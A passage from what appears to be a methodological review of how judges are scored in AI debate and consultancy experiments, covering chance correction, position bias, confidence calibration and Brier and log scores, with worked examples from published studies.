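| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

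In the three successful pairs, the false acceptance rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points while the false rejection rate stayed roughly the same. If the judges had just become more cautious, they would have rejected more correct solutions too. The critic therefore seems to have helped them find errors, for example by supplying an input on which a program failed. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and leaving out the later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

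In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic classified solutions about as well as the judge did without a critic. A judge that deferred to such a critic would have replaced its own errors with about as many of the critic's. The judges in these pairs also checked solutions far less often after a critic gave an opinion, and tended to treat the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at classifying solutions and the judge verifies the critic's claims, but they acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish this as a rule.

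### Starting below chance

Judges can also score below 50 percent, because a false belief does worse than a guess. The know-or-guess model has no place for false beliefs, but it is easy to add one. Suppose a judge knows the answers to a share k of two-option questions, firmly believes the wrong answer on a share b, and guesses on the rest. Then

chance-corrected accuracy = k − b.

A judge with as many misconceptions as correct beliefs scores 50 percent, the same as a judge who knows nothing. Replacing a misconception with a guess raises the expected score by half a correct answer, just as replacing a guess with knowledge does. A debate could therefore raise a low score by making judges less sure of their false beliefs, without teaching them the right answers.

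Carro and colleagues deliberately included judges with false beliefs. They first asked people about a general claim, such as whether anyone has developed supersonic aircraft, and then about a related specific claim, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely supported research into them. The judges answered the specific question before and after reading a debate about it. In each condition, about half of the judges held the true general belief and the rest held the false one. When the groups were uneven, the experimenters randomly removed participants from the larger one.

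Carro and colleagues give several reasons for this balance. It lets them see whether a debate corrects judges who start out wrong and whether it misleads those who start out right. It also stops one condition from looking better only because its judges began with more accurate beliefs. Because the judges answer before the debate, the experimenters can distinguish what the judges already knew from what they learned in the debate.

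The balance also affects the starting score. If both groups answered the specific question in line with their general belief equally often, the average would be exactly 50 percent, however strongly they held those beliefs. Among the 92 people who judged debates, those with the false belief followed it more often, which lowered the average to 41.3 percent. The numbers of changed answers in this table are computed from the published percentages.

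| General belief before the debate | Judges | Right before | Right after | Changed to right | Changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 6 | 2 |
| False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 13 | 2 |
| All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |

The overall gain of 16.3 points was statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests), but that test compares the judges with their own earlier answers, not with chance. If all 92 judges had guessed at random the second time, their expected score would still have risen from 41.3 to 50 percent, more than half of the gain. The final score, 53 right answers out of 92, is not clearly above chance, since random guessing would land at least this far from 50 percent about 18 times in 100. The starting score is not clearly below chance either (p of about 0.12), and the people assigned to consultancy in the same study began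 at 51 percent.

The score of the judges with false general beliefs rose from 20 to 44 percent after the debate, but coin tosses would have raised it to 50 percent. The score of the judges with true beliefs also rose, whereas coin tosses would have lowered it.

The individual changes give a better test of whether the debates conveyed information. Only 4 of the 38 judges who began with the right answer abandoned it, whereas about 19 would have done so if all of them had tossed a coin. Another possibility is that the debates unsettled only some judges, who then guessed again. Judges who started out wrong could only change to the right answer, so many of these changes would look like corrections. If the 23 judges who changed their answers had been a random selection from the two groups, about 15 of them would have moved to the right answer. In fact 19 did, and a result at least that good would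 occur by luck about 3 times in 100. This is some evidence that the debates helped people find the truth, but it rests on four extra corrections and makes no allowance for the number of tests in the study.

Consultancy left the judges' average accuracy almost unchanged, at 51 percent before and 49 percent after. But 34 of the 80 judges in that condition changed their answers, 16 to the right one and 18 to the wrong one.

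Random changes lower the scores of judges that start well above chance. GPT-5.2 answered 84.9 percent of the questions correctly before the debates, and guessing again on a tenth of them would have lowered its score by about 3.5 points. Its rise to 90.4 percent is therefore harder to attribute to noise than an equal rise from below 50 percent.

Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85 to 79 percent, but its changes look much like noise. It changed 22 of 190 answers, 17 of them from right to wrong. Because most of its original answers were right, 22 changes made at random would have included about 19 of that kind. The debates seem to have led the model to change some answers, with neither the right nor the wrong debaters being more persuasive.

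Models started with high scores because they probably knew most of the facts already, which left few errors for a debate to correct. To get the same balance as with people, Carro and colleagues also ran models with instructions to hold either the true or the false general belief. Averaged over both versions, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 52 percent before the debates and 51 percent after them. It was not guessing in either case:

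| Belief in the instructions | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 91% | 93% | 92% | 75% |
| False | 13% | 8% | 11% | 21% |
| Average | 52% | 51% | 52% | 48% |

After debates, both versions of the judge moved slightly further towards the belief in their instructions. These shifts were not statistically significant, but larger shifts in the same directions appeared when the question after the debate concerned a related claim. After consultancies, both versions' scores moved towards 50 percent. Carro and colleagues interpret this as the judge deferring to the consultant whatever its initial belief. Deferring to a consultant who is wrong half the time would move both scores towards 50 percent.

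## Answer position and the judge's preference for a slot

If the right answer always came first, a judge who always picked the first answer would score 100 percent without reading anything. Few judges always pick the same position, but many have some position bias, a tendency to choose an answer because of its place or label rather than its content.

To include position bias in the know-or-guess model, suppose the judge knows the answers to a share k of two-option questions and picks the first slot with probability b on the rest. If the right answer comes first with probability q, the expected accuracy is

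k + (1 − k)·[b·q + (1 − b)·(1 − q)].

The term in brackets is the share of guesses that are correct. The table gives computed values for a judge who picks the first slot on 80 percent of guesses.

| Place of the right answer | Accuracy if k = 40% | Accuracy if k = 60% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always first | 88% | 92% | 4 points |
| First half the time | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Always second | 52% | 68% | 16 points |

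If the right answer always comes first, the usual correction for guessing turns an accuracy of 88 percent into 76, although the judge knows only 40 percent of the answers. With balanced positions, the correction gives the correct 40 percent. Balancing therefore stops position bias from inflating the score, but because of guessing, accuracy still rises only 10 points when the share of answers the judge knows rises by 20.

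An unbalanced test is most misleading when the judge's bias toward a slot differs between protocols. Suppose a judge knows 40 percent of the answers both with and without a debate and guesses the rest, picking the first slot on 50 percent of guesses when unaided and on 80 percent after a debate. If the right answer always comes first, accuracy rises from 70 to 88 percent and the debate seems to have helped. With balanced positions, accuracy is 70 percent both times.

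### Position bias with graded evidence

In the know-or-guess model, position bias only affects questions where the judge is guessing, so it does no harm on a balanced test. In the graded-evidence model it competes with the evidence on every question. Let c be the judge's preference for the first slot, measured in standard deviations of the difference between the two impressions. The judge's accuracy is then

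Φ(d′/√2 + c) when the right answer comes first, and
Φ(d′/√2 − c) when it comes second.

An unbiased judge with a d′ of 1 is right 76 percent of the time. A judge with the same d′ but a c of 1 is right 96 percent of the time in one order and 38 percent in the other, an average of about 67 percent. The bias corrects some wrong verdicts in the favourable order but reverses more right ones in the other. It also reduces the accuracy gained from a higher d′, even when positions are balanced. Raising d′ from 0.5 to 1 adds about 12 percentage points for an unbiased judge and 8.5 for this one.

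The two models therefore interpret the same pair of scores differently. In the know-or-guess model, 96 and 38 percent come from a judge who knows about 34 percent of the answers and nearly always guesses the first slot. In the graded-evidence model, they come from a judge who would score 76 percent without the bias, or 52 percent after correction for guessing. An experimenter who reports accuracy separately for each order lets readers calculate

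d′ = [z(p₁) + z(p₂)]/√2,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and z is the inverse of Φ. The preference c cancels out of this sum. It does not cancel when the experimenter averages the accuracies first.

### Swapping or randomizing the order in debates

Khan and colleagues kept the labels A and B out of the debaters' instructions, so they could show model judges each debate with the answers in both orders without running it again. They warn that omitting this swap might artificially inflate accuracy. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest position bias of their judges under every protocol. GPT-4-Turbo's bias was similar to that of human judges, except that the humans were more biased when they had only the question and the two answers.

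Khan and colleagues considered using GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without chat training, to measure confidence, but found that it always chose A. They had expected GPT-4-Turbo to be about 50 percent confident whenever swapping the answers reversed its verdict. Its average confidence was lower in these cases, but it sometimes reversed its verdict while remaining over 98 percent confident. They reported this in "25% of the total cases", which probably means a quarter of the reversals but could mean a quarter of all verdicts.

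Kenton and colleagues measured the average position of the chosen answer on their nine tasks. Judges often favoured one position, and did so more after debates than under other protocols. In both studies the debater assigned to the first slot also spoke first in the transcript, so a preference for that slot could come from the label, the place in the list or the order of the arguments.

In Kenton and colleagues' study, running both orders did not significantly change the mean accuracy and reduced the variance only slightly. They conclude that randomizing the order is enough. The formulas predict this result, because the single-order runs already placed the right answer at random and q was about one half either way. The result does not show that position bias is harmless, because in the graded-evidence model the bias lowers the score equally under both designs.

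Kenton and colleagues report in a footnote, citing private communication, that the single-order runs of Khan and colleagues always put the right answer first. A judge like GPT-4-Base would have scored 100 percent in those runs. This does not inflate the headline accuracies for model judges, including the 76 percent for debate, because they come from runs in both orders.

Randomizing leaves some noise that swapping removes. With 50 questions and a coin toss for each, the share of right answers in the first slot will usually be within 14 points of one half. For the judge who knows 40 percent of the answers and picks the first slot on 80 percent of guesses, a 14-point imbalance shifts accuracy by 5 points. Experimenters can avoid this without extra work by putting exactly half of the right answers first.

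Whether to judge each question in both answer orders depends on how hard it is to produce new questions. With 128 questions judged once each, and the answers in random order, the calculated 95 percent margin of error for this judge's accuracy is 7.9 points. Judging the same questions in both orders reduces the margin to 5.7 points, and judging 256 different questions once each reduces it to 5.6. The two methods are therefore about equally precise, but in Khan and colleagues' setup each new question needed a new debate, whereas a swap needed only a second verdict.

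### Requiring the same choice in both orders

Some experimenters show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and count a verdict only if it stays the same. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), which used GPT-5.1 to compare answers from different systems, recorded a win only when the model preferred the same answer in both orders. On questions with a known answer, this rule gives credit only when the judge picks the right answer both times.

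The rule has no single chance level. These computed values are for judges who know none of the answers to a balanced set of two-option questions.

| How the judge chooses | Ordinary accuracy | Right in both orders | Same slot in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin each time | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Picks the first slot 80% of the time | 50% | 16% | 68% |
| Always picks the first slot | 50% | 0% | 100% |
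| Picks an answer at random and sticks to it | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The four judges' scores under the both-orders rule would still differ if they knew some of the answers. If each judge knew 40 percent of the answers and behaved as in the table on the rest, all four would have an ordinary accuracy of 70 percent, but their scores under the both-orders rule would be 55, 50, 40 and 70 percent. Correcting those scores for a chance level of 25 percent gives the true figure of 40 percent only for the coin tosser.

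Coin tossing is also a poor description of many model judges. Experimenters often run them at a temperature of zero, which makes a model choose its most probable output and so mostly repeat itself. An unsure judge run this way will tend to stay with either one slot or one answer, and its chance level under the both-orders rule could be anywhere between 0 and 50 percent.

Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, apply a much stricter version of the rule. They shuffle the options, remove wrong ones or replace them with "none of the above", which yields 26 versions of a five-option question. Their strict score S counts a question only if the model answers every version correctly. They then reduce the ordinary accuracy A to

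A·[1 − (A − S)].

GPT-4o's strict score was at least 10 points below its ordinary accuracy. MedLlama3, a medical model with similar ordinary accuracy, lost more than half of its score under strict scoring.

Cavalin and colleagues argue that full consistency rules out random guessing. This is true if the model guesses afresh on each of the 26 versions, because it would almost never be right every time, and its S would be close to zero. But with five options, its A would be 0.2 and its adjusted score would be 0.16. A model that keeps the same guess throughout could also pass all 26 versions if that guess happens to be right.

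*Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026) gives an example of stable choices that show little competence. Seven language models hinted at a hidden pair of objects by choosing one option from a fixed menu. Huynh analysed their choices under three scoring rules, which gave 21 combinations of model and rule. In all 21, the choices depended reliably on the objects shown. But in eight, the models' performance on the main measure was statistically indistinguishable from random choice, and in five the choices described the objects worse than random choices would have.

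A debate judge could be consistent in the same unhelpful way, for example by always siding with the more confident debater. If confidence were unrelated to the truth, a debate that led a randomly guessing judge to do this would raise the judge's score under the both-orders rule from 25 to 50 percent. Ordinary accuracy would stay at 50 percent, so an experimenter who reports both scores can detect this false gain.

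### Position bias in judges of 2025 and 2026

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including leading models released up to April 2026. They used MT-Bench, a set of paired answers with human preferences, and measured how far the share of wins for slot A was from 50 percent when each pair appeared in both orders. The results for six of the judges show the range:

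| Judge | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 points |

Small and cheap models tended to be more biased, but GPT-5.4, a recent model from a leading developer, also had a good deal of bias. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and caution that the results might differ with it on.

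Repeating the same test does not reveal position bias, because a judge that picked slot A every time would have perfect test-retest reliability. Qwen 3 8B, the most biased judge, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, meaning it almost always gave the same verdict when it saw the same pair in the same order.

Small distances from 50 percent are hard to interpret if judges can declare ties, because an unbiased judge would then choose slot A less than half the time. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 7.7 percent of MT-Bench pairs after the answers swapped slots. If every verdict named a winner, its rate of choosing slot A could differ from 50 percent by at most half of that, or 3.9 points, but Norman and colleagues report a difference of 5.7 points. Ties might explain the discrepancy.

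The share of verdicts that change when the answers are swapped also depends on the questions. Norman and colleagues measured this for 16 judges, and the median share rose from 9 percent on MT-Bench to 17 percent on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's share rose from 12.7 to 38 percent, so it could have been right in both orders on at most 62 percent of JudgeBench questions. But the share fell by about 40 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

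Other measurements vary at least as widely:

- In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), verdicts on 1,120 pairs of answers were inconsistent after a swap 25.3 percent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2 percent for the older Llama 3 8B.
- *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini chose the same slot in both orders on 78.7 percent of pairs in one set of long texts.
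- *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of judgments about advertising in chatbot answers, found an average error rate of 31.4 percent after swaps across eight judges. Even the best judge had a rate of 24.4 percent.
- In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which was not significantly different from chance. By calculation, a sample this small is compatible with any rate from about 41 to 75 percent.

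GPT-4o-mini's 78.7 percent is well above the 50 percent that coin tosses would produce, which suggests a preference for one slot. A rate below 50 percent could come from such a preference or from random verdicts on some of the questions. The experimenter can tell which by checking whether the inconsistent verdicts mostly favour one slot or are split evenly between the two.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) links inconsistency to how close the two answers are in quality. If a slot preference adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a verdict (the logarithm of the odds that the judge prefers one answer to the other), it can reverse the verdict only when the judge's preference between the answers is weaker than that amount. The paper argues that close pairs often dominate measures of inconsistency but matter least for ranking models. This is less reassuring for oversight, where experimenters deliberately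 choose questions that the judge finds hard. Pairing the right answer with the most tempting wrong one, as Khan and colleagues did, should leave more room for position bias than using a random wrong one.

These rates cannot replace measuring bias in debates, because they come from comparisons of finished answers, and Kenton and colleagues found more bias after debates than under other protocols.

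### Estimating the preference and removing it

In 2023, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* how far the position of the right answer can move a score on four-option questions. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1 percent on MMLU with the right answers in their original places, 68.2 percent when all were in slot A and 41.2 percent when all were in slot D. With every right answer in slot A, it beat GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had been 14 points ahead on the original test.

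They also tried to separate the effect of an option's letter from that of its place. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on MMLU, they measured how much the model's accuracy varied with which of the four options was correct. Shuffling the letters reduced this figure only from 5.5 to 5.1, but removing them reduced it to 1.0, so the model's bias came mostly from the letters. In some other models, considerable bias remained without the letters. Telling GPT-3.5-Turbo to treat the options fairly did not help, and asking it to reason step by step helped only a little.

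Zheng and colleagues' remedy, called PriDe, treats the probability a model gives to each letter as a product of two parts:

P(letter) ∝ P(preference for the letter) × P(belief in the option beside it).

One way to estimate a judge's preference for certain letters is to rotate the options so that each one appears beside each letter once, then average each letter's log probability over the rotations. The judge's beliefs about the options add the same constant to every letter's average, so the averages differ only because of the preference. Dividing the original probabilities by the estimated preference leaves the judge's belief about the content. The method needs no answer key, and estimating the preference on about 5 percent of the questions was enough to correct the others.

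With two options, a single swap is enough to separate a judge's preference for a slot from its preference for an answer. Suppose a judge gives the first slot a probability of 90 percent in one order and 60 percent after the swap. It picks the first slot both times, but we can still work out which answer it prefers from the probabilities. The odds for the first slot are 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, and their geometric mean, about 3.7 to 1, is the preference for the slot. Dividing 9 by 3.7 leaves odds of about 2.4 to 1, or a probability of 71 percent, in favour of the answer that was originally first.

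In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) model a judge's slot preference as having opposite effects on the log-odds in the two orders. They prove that averaging the log-odds for an answer across both orders cancels this preference, and that data from only one order cannot separate it from a real preference for the answer. If a judge reports only verdicts, experimenters can still estimate the slot preference from many swapped pairs.

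Averaging a judge's log-odds over both answer orders before choosing can recover accuracy that balancing the orders cannot. For a judge with a d′ of 1 and a slot preference of one standard deviation, averaging the verdicts over both orders gives 67 percent accuracy. Averaging the log-odds gives 76 percent if the judge forms the same impressions both times, and up to 84 percent if the noise in the two readings is independent. When the noise is independent, the second reading adds information, so an experimenter should also give the unaided judge two readings before attributing any difference in accuracy to debate.

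Both methods assume that a judge's belief about the content does not depend on the order. That assumption is less certain in a debate, where swapping the answers can also change which argument the judge reads first. Zheng and colleagues also found that using a preference estimated on one subject to correct answers on a very different one could slightly lower accuracy. PriDe also needs the model's answer probabilities. GPT-3.5-Turbo did not provide these, so Zheng and colleagues approximated them by sampling 100 answers per question.

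Zhang and colleagues point out that forced choices, which do not allow ties, also hide how often a judge saw no difference between the answers. A 60–40 split in favor of the first answer could come from a judge that slightly prefers it on every reading, or from one that prefers it 20 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random. Offering a third verdict, "cannot tell", lets an experimenter measure some of this uncertainty directly, although a judge may still guess instead of using it.

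Slot preferences can also affect training when the judge's probabilities serve as rewards. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes debaters whose reward depended on the difference between the judge's logits for A and B, which equals the log-odds. A constant preference for A would raise the reward of every debater in that slot and lower the opponent's by the same amount. This averages out if honest and dishonest debaters are in slot A equally often, but if the right answer is usually there, training favours honest debaters because of their slot.

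The judge in that project also learned from the right answers, so it could have picked up any imbalance in their positions. A second judge, trained on the same questions without the arguments, could also have learned to exploit any imbalance present in both the training and test questions, but its accuracy on the test questions barely changed, from 67.2 to 67.0 percent. The accuracy of the judge that read the arguments rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent.

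## Judge confidence and calibration

On a two-option question, accuracy depends only on which answer the judge finds more likely, so it ignores how confident the judge is. Suppose a judge gives the right answer a probability of 45 percent on every question, and debate raises this to 55 percent. Accuracy rises from 0 to 100 percent. If better debates then raise the probability to 95 percent, accuracy stays at 100 percent.

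Real judges are more confident on some questions than on others, so the jumps are smaller. But a protocol still gets credit only for questions on which it moves the judge across 50 percent. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* about multiple-choice tests of language models during training. Raising a model's probability for the right answer doesn't improve its accuracy until that answer becomes the most probable. They found the probability of the right answer was a more useful measure for small models, while accuracy became more competitive for larger ones.

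Some evidence from debate training suggests that the discarded information is useful. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to argue about QuALITY stories before a model judge. Their training method normally uses only which of two speeches did better, but they changed it to use how much better, based on the judge's confidence. Debaters trained on the logarithm of that confidence won 67 percent of debates against debaters trained the standard way, and those trained on its log-odds won 71 percent. Training on the confidence itself worked slightly better than either.

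### Judges with the wrong cutoff

A judge can score at chance even when its confidence perfectly separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Suppose a judge in the accept-or-reject format gives every correct answer a confidence of 80 percent and every incorrect answer 60 percent, and half the answers are correct. With a cutoff of 50 percent, it accepts everything and is right half the time, but with a cutoff of 70 percent it would always be right. Its AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence than a random incorrect one, is 1 regardless of the cutoff. If a critic lowered the judge's confidence in incorrect answers from 60 to 45 percent, accuracy at the 50 percent cutoff would rise from 50 to 100 percent, while AUROC would stay at 1.

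Assigned consultancy has the same problem, because the judge sees one side and experimenters usually count it as agreeing with the consultant if its confidence in the consultant's answer is above 50 percent. Arnesen and colleagues tested a version that avoids this by running a separate consultancy for each of the two answers and averaging the results, which amounts to picking the answer whose consultant the judge believed more. A judge that is 90 percent confident in the correct consultant and 70 percent confident in the incorrect one scores 50 percent on single consultancies but gets the combined question right.

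Combining the consultancies raised accuracy from 68 to 72 percent. Arnesen and colleagues had expected a gain, partly because averaging corrects for confidence that is systematically too high or too low. But comparing two answers is easier than judging one, so the gain is not good evidence that the judge's cutoff was wrong. In the graded-evidence model, a judge who scores 68 percent on single answers with an ideal cutoff would score about 75 percent when comparing two. Arnesen and colleagues had also already trained their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, to be less trusting. Before that training, it sided with the consultant 72 percent of the time.

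An experimenter can look for a better cutoff but must choose it using different questions from those used for the final score. If the experimenter picked the best cutoff after the judge had rated 25 correct and 25 incorrect answers, a judge with random confidence would have an expected score of about 58 percent on those answers.

### Brier, log and skill scores

Scoring rules evaluate the judge's probabilities directly. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the right answer. It is 0 if the judge was certain and right, and negative otherwise. The Brier score is a squared error, so lower is better, and it has two versions. One sums the squared errors over all the options. The other takes a single probability, such as the judge's confidence in its chosen answer, and squares its distance from 1 if the answer is right or from 0 if it is wrong.

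These are the expected scores of a judge who gives every option the same probability:

| Score | Two options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, summed over options | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Brier, single probability | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Log, base 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Log, natural | −0.69 | −1.39 |

A Brier score of 0.3 on a two-option test is therefore better than guessing in one convention and worse in the other. The scores in the table are for a guesser who assigns equal probability to every option. A judge who tosses a coin and claims to be certain has an expected single-probability Brier score of 0.5, and a log score of minus infinity after the first mistake.

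The skill score puts these measures on a common scale:

skill = 1 − (judge's average score)/(score of uniform guessing).

The Brier skill score is 0 for a judge who gives every option the same probability and 1 for a judge who is always certain and right. With two options, it is the same in both Brier conventions. Like chance-corrected accuracy, it can be negative.

In the opening example, the rise from 45 to 55 percent improves the single-probability Brier score from 0.30 to 0.20, and the rise from 55 to 95 percent improves it to almost zero. The log score in base 2 goes from −1.15 to −0.86 and then to −0.07. Both scores improve more with the second rise, which does not change accuracy.

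The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A judge who is right on 84 percent of two-option questions but always claims 99 percent confidence has a Brier score of 0.16, much better than the 0.25 for guessing. Its log score is −1.08, which is worse than guessing, because each mistake scores −6.6.

### Calibration and discrimination

A judge is well calibrated if its answers are right as often as its confidence implies. A well-calibrated judge can still be uninformative. On two-option questions, for example, a judge that knows nothing and always reports 50 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated. To be informative, a judge also needs discrimination, which here means being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

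The Brier score combines both with accuracy. Suppose a share w of the judgments has a stated confidence c, and a share r of these are right. If a is the judge's overall accuracy and the sums run over all levels of confidence, the single-probability Brier score is

a·(1 − a) + Σ w·(c − r)² − Σ w·(r − a)².

The first term depends only on accuracy, the second is the calibration error, and the third is the credit for discrimination. In this computed example, each judge answers 70 percent of two-option questions correctly.

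| Stated confidence | Share right at that confidence | Brier | Brier skill | Log score (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.16 | −0.88 |
| 90% on half, 50% on half | 90% and 50% | 0.17 | 0.32 | −0.73 |
| 95% on half, 85% on half | 90% and 50% | 0.23 | 0.07 | −0.99 |
| Always 95% | 70% | 0.27 | −0.09 | −1.35 |

The judge in the third row discriminates as well as the judge in the second but overstates its confidence. An experimenter who knows this can read its 95 percent as 90 and its 85 percent as 50 and recover the second judge's scores. The experimenter could also read the fourth judge's constant 95 percent as 70, which would give it the scores in the first row, but its confidence would still not distinguish doubtful answers from the rest.

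### Human judges in debates about stories

In Michael and colleagues' comparison of debate and consultancy, the experts were either people or GPT-4, and the judges were always people. The judges stated a probability for each answer. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time they extended the session. A display showed the score they would get for each answer if it were right, and they learned the right answer after each session.

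In this table, the third column excludes the penalty, assuming judges incurred it once per round. The last column gives the score of a judge with the same accuracy who always states that accuracy as their confidence. Both columns are computed.

| Experts and protocol | Accuracy | Log score without penalty | Log score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | −0.76 | −0.63 |
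| Human consultancy | 74% | −1.04 | −0.83 |
| AI debate | 78% | −1.01 | −0.76 |
| AI consultancy | 80% | −0.95 | −0.72 |

When GPT-4 was the expert, judges were right about four times in five, but their log scores were close to −1, the score for always answering 50 percent. Michael and colleagues note that, with the penalty included, the average judge would have scored better by tossing a coin at the start in every setting except human debate. Confident mistakes explain much of this. In all four settings, judges were overconfident when they claimed 90 to 100 percent confidence. Even in human debates, they were right only 88 percent of the time when they claimed at least 95 percent.

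At lower levels of confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. Michael and colleagues summarize calibration with the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping judgments by confidence. It was 0.11 for human debate and 0.16 or 0.17 for the other settings. Small samples raise this error even when a judge is perfectly calibrated. By a rough calculation that spreads the judgments evenly over five groups, a perfectly calibrated judge would have an error of about 0.06 with the 154 human debates and 0.08 with the 76 AI consultancies, so sample size may account for some of the difference.

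AI debate had the lowest calibration error when Michael and colleagues included the probabilities judges stated during a session as well as at the end. They attribute this to the many probabilities between 50 and 60 percent, where judges were better calibrated. The low error therefore partly reflects judges who remained unsure.

Khan and colleagues asked human judges for a confidence between 5 and 95 percent, and found them underconfident after debates. In static debates, where judges only read the transcript, they were at least 75 percent confident on 65 percent of the questions, and right on 94 percent of those. Their overall accuracy was 88 percent, so they must have been right on about 77 percent of the remaining questions, which is consistent with underconfidence because their confidence on those was below 75 percent. The scale may have contributed to the underconfidence, since it stopped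 at 95 percent and ruled out the most extreme claims, where Michael and colleagues' judges did badly.

Khan and colleagues also report that judges were better calibrated after debates than after consultancies, citing lower Brier scores. But higher accuracy alone can lower a Brier score. Judges were right 88 percent of the time after debates and 78 percent after consultancies. If they had always stated those figures as their confidence, they would have been perfectly calibrated in both cases, yet their Brier scores would have been 0.11 and 0.17. It is more useful to compare accuracy after dropping low-confidence judgments, because Khan and colleagues did this at every level of confidence and found higher accuracy after debates each time.

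Confidence ratings also helped in combining several judges' answers to the same question. The best methods gave more weight to confident judgments and raised accuracy after debates from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent. A simple majority vote helped too, so only part of this gain comes from the confidence ratings.

### Overconfident model judges

Model judges were consistently overconfident in Khan and colleagues' study, even when they reversed a verdict after an order swap. The study measured confidence using the probabilities that GPT-4-Turbo gave to the letters A and B after reading the same transcripts as the human judges. Debate stayed ahead of consultancy when the model's less confident judgments were excluded. But after consultancies, even the few judgments the model was most confident in were not highly accurate, so a user could not have relied on its confidence to find the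 trustworthy verdicts.

Arnesen and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked GPT-4-Turbo to write its confidence as a number. They trained it further on the human judgments from the two earlier studies and then took its confidence from the probabilities it gave to each debater's name. The resulting judge was more accurate and better calibrated after both debates and consultancies. The original judge's overconfidence was therefore at least partly correctable, although the check used the same kind of question as the training.

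### Confidence about contested claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judges with strong views, unlike those in the story experiments, who began with little idea of the answer. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones, who judged whether claims about the disease were true or false. GPT-4o argued both sides in debates and one randomly assigned side in consultancies. The judges gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 before and after each of 896 sessions, half of them debates.

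Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy. Debate's final advantage was about 15 points among people with mainstream beliefs. Among sceptics it was about 5 points and not statistically significant. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports an overall advantage for debate of 4 to 10 percent across the two subjects.

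Confidence ratings record shifts in judges' beliefs that accuracy scores do not. Judges changed their answer in only 24 to 28 percent of debates, depending on their prior beliefs. But in about 59 percent of debates they moved towards the truth, by becoming surer of a right answer, becoming less sure of a wrong one, or switching to the right one. They did so in 47 to 50 percent of consultancies.

Judges were overconfident after both protocols, especially when they reported more than 80 percent confidence. Their Brier score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. These values appear to follow the single-probability convention, which gives skill scores of 0.08 and −0.34. Someone who always said 50 percent would therefore have done nearly as well as the debate judges and much better than the consultancy judges.

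Accuracy accounts for about 0.03 of the 0.10 gap between the protocols, since judges who always stated their true accuracy as their confidence would have scored 0.21 after debates and 0.24 after consultancies. The remaining 0.07 comes from the confidence ratings, which is evidence that debate improved these ratings as well as people's answers. In both conditions, though, a constant confidence would have scored better than the ratings people gave.

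The 0-to-100 scale makes these scores less certain. On a true-or-false question, anyone who thinks an answer is less than 50 percent likely to be right should choose the other one. Yet in 85 sessions people began with a confidence of 40 or lower in their own answer. By calculation from the published rates, 44 of those answers (52 percent) were right. These people probably used low numbers to mean "unsure", but a Brier score treats such numbers as a belief that the answer was probably wrong. A scale that runs from 50 to 100 for the chosen answer, as in Arnesen and colleagues' study, avoids this ambiguity.

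### Penalties for wrong answers

When a judge may decline to answer, but a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, the judge can only gain by answering, however unsure it is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that tests scored this way encourage language models to guess instead of admitting uncertainty. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA, gave no credit for "I don't know". They make the same argument about accuracy-based tests in a 2026 *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

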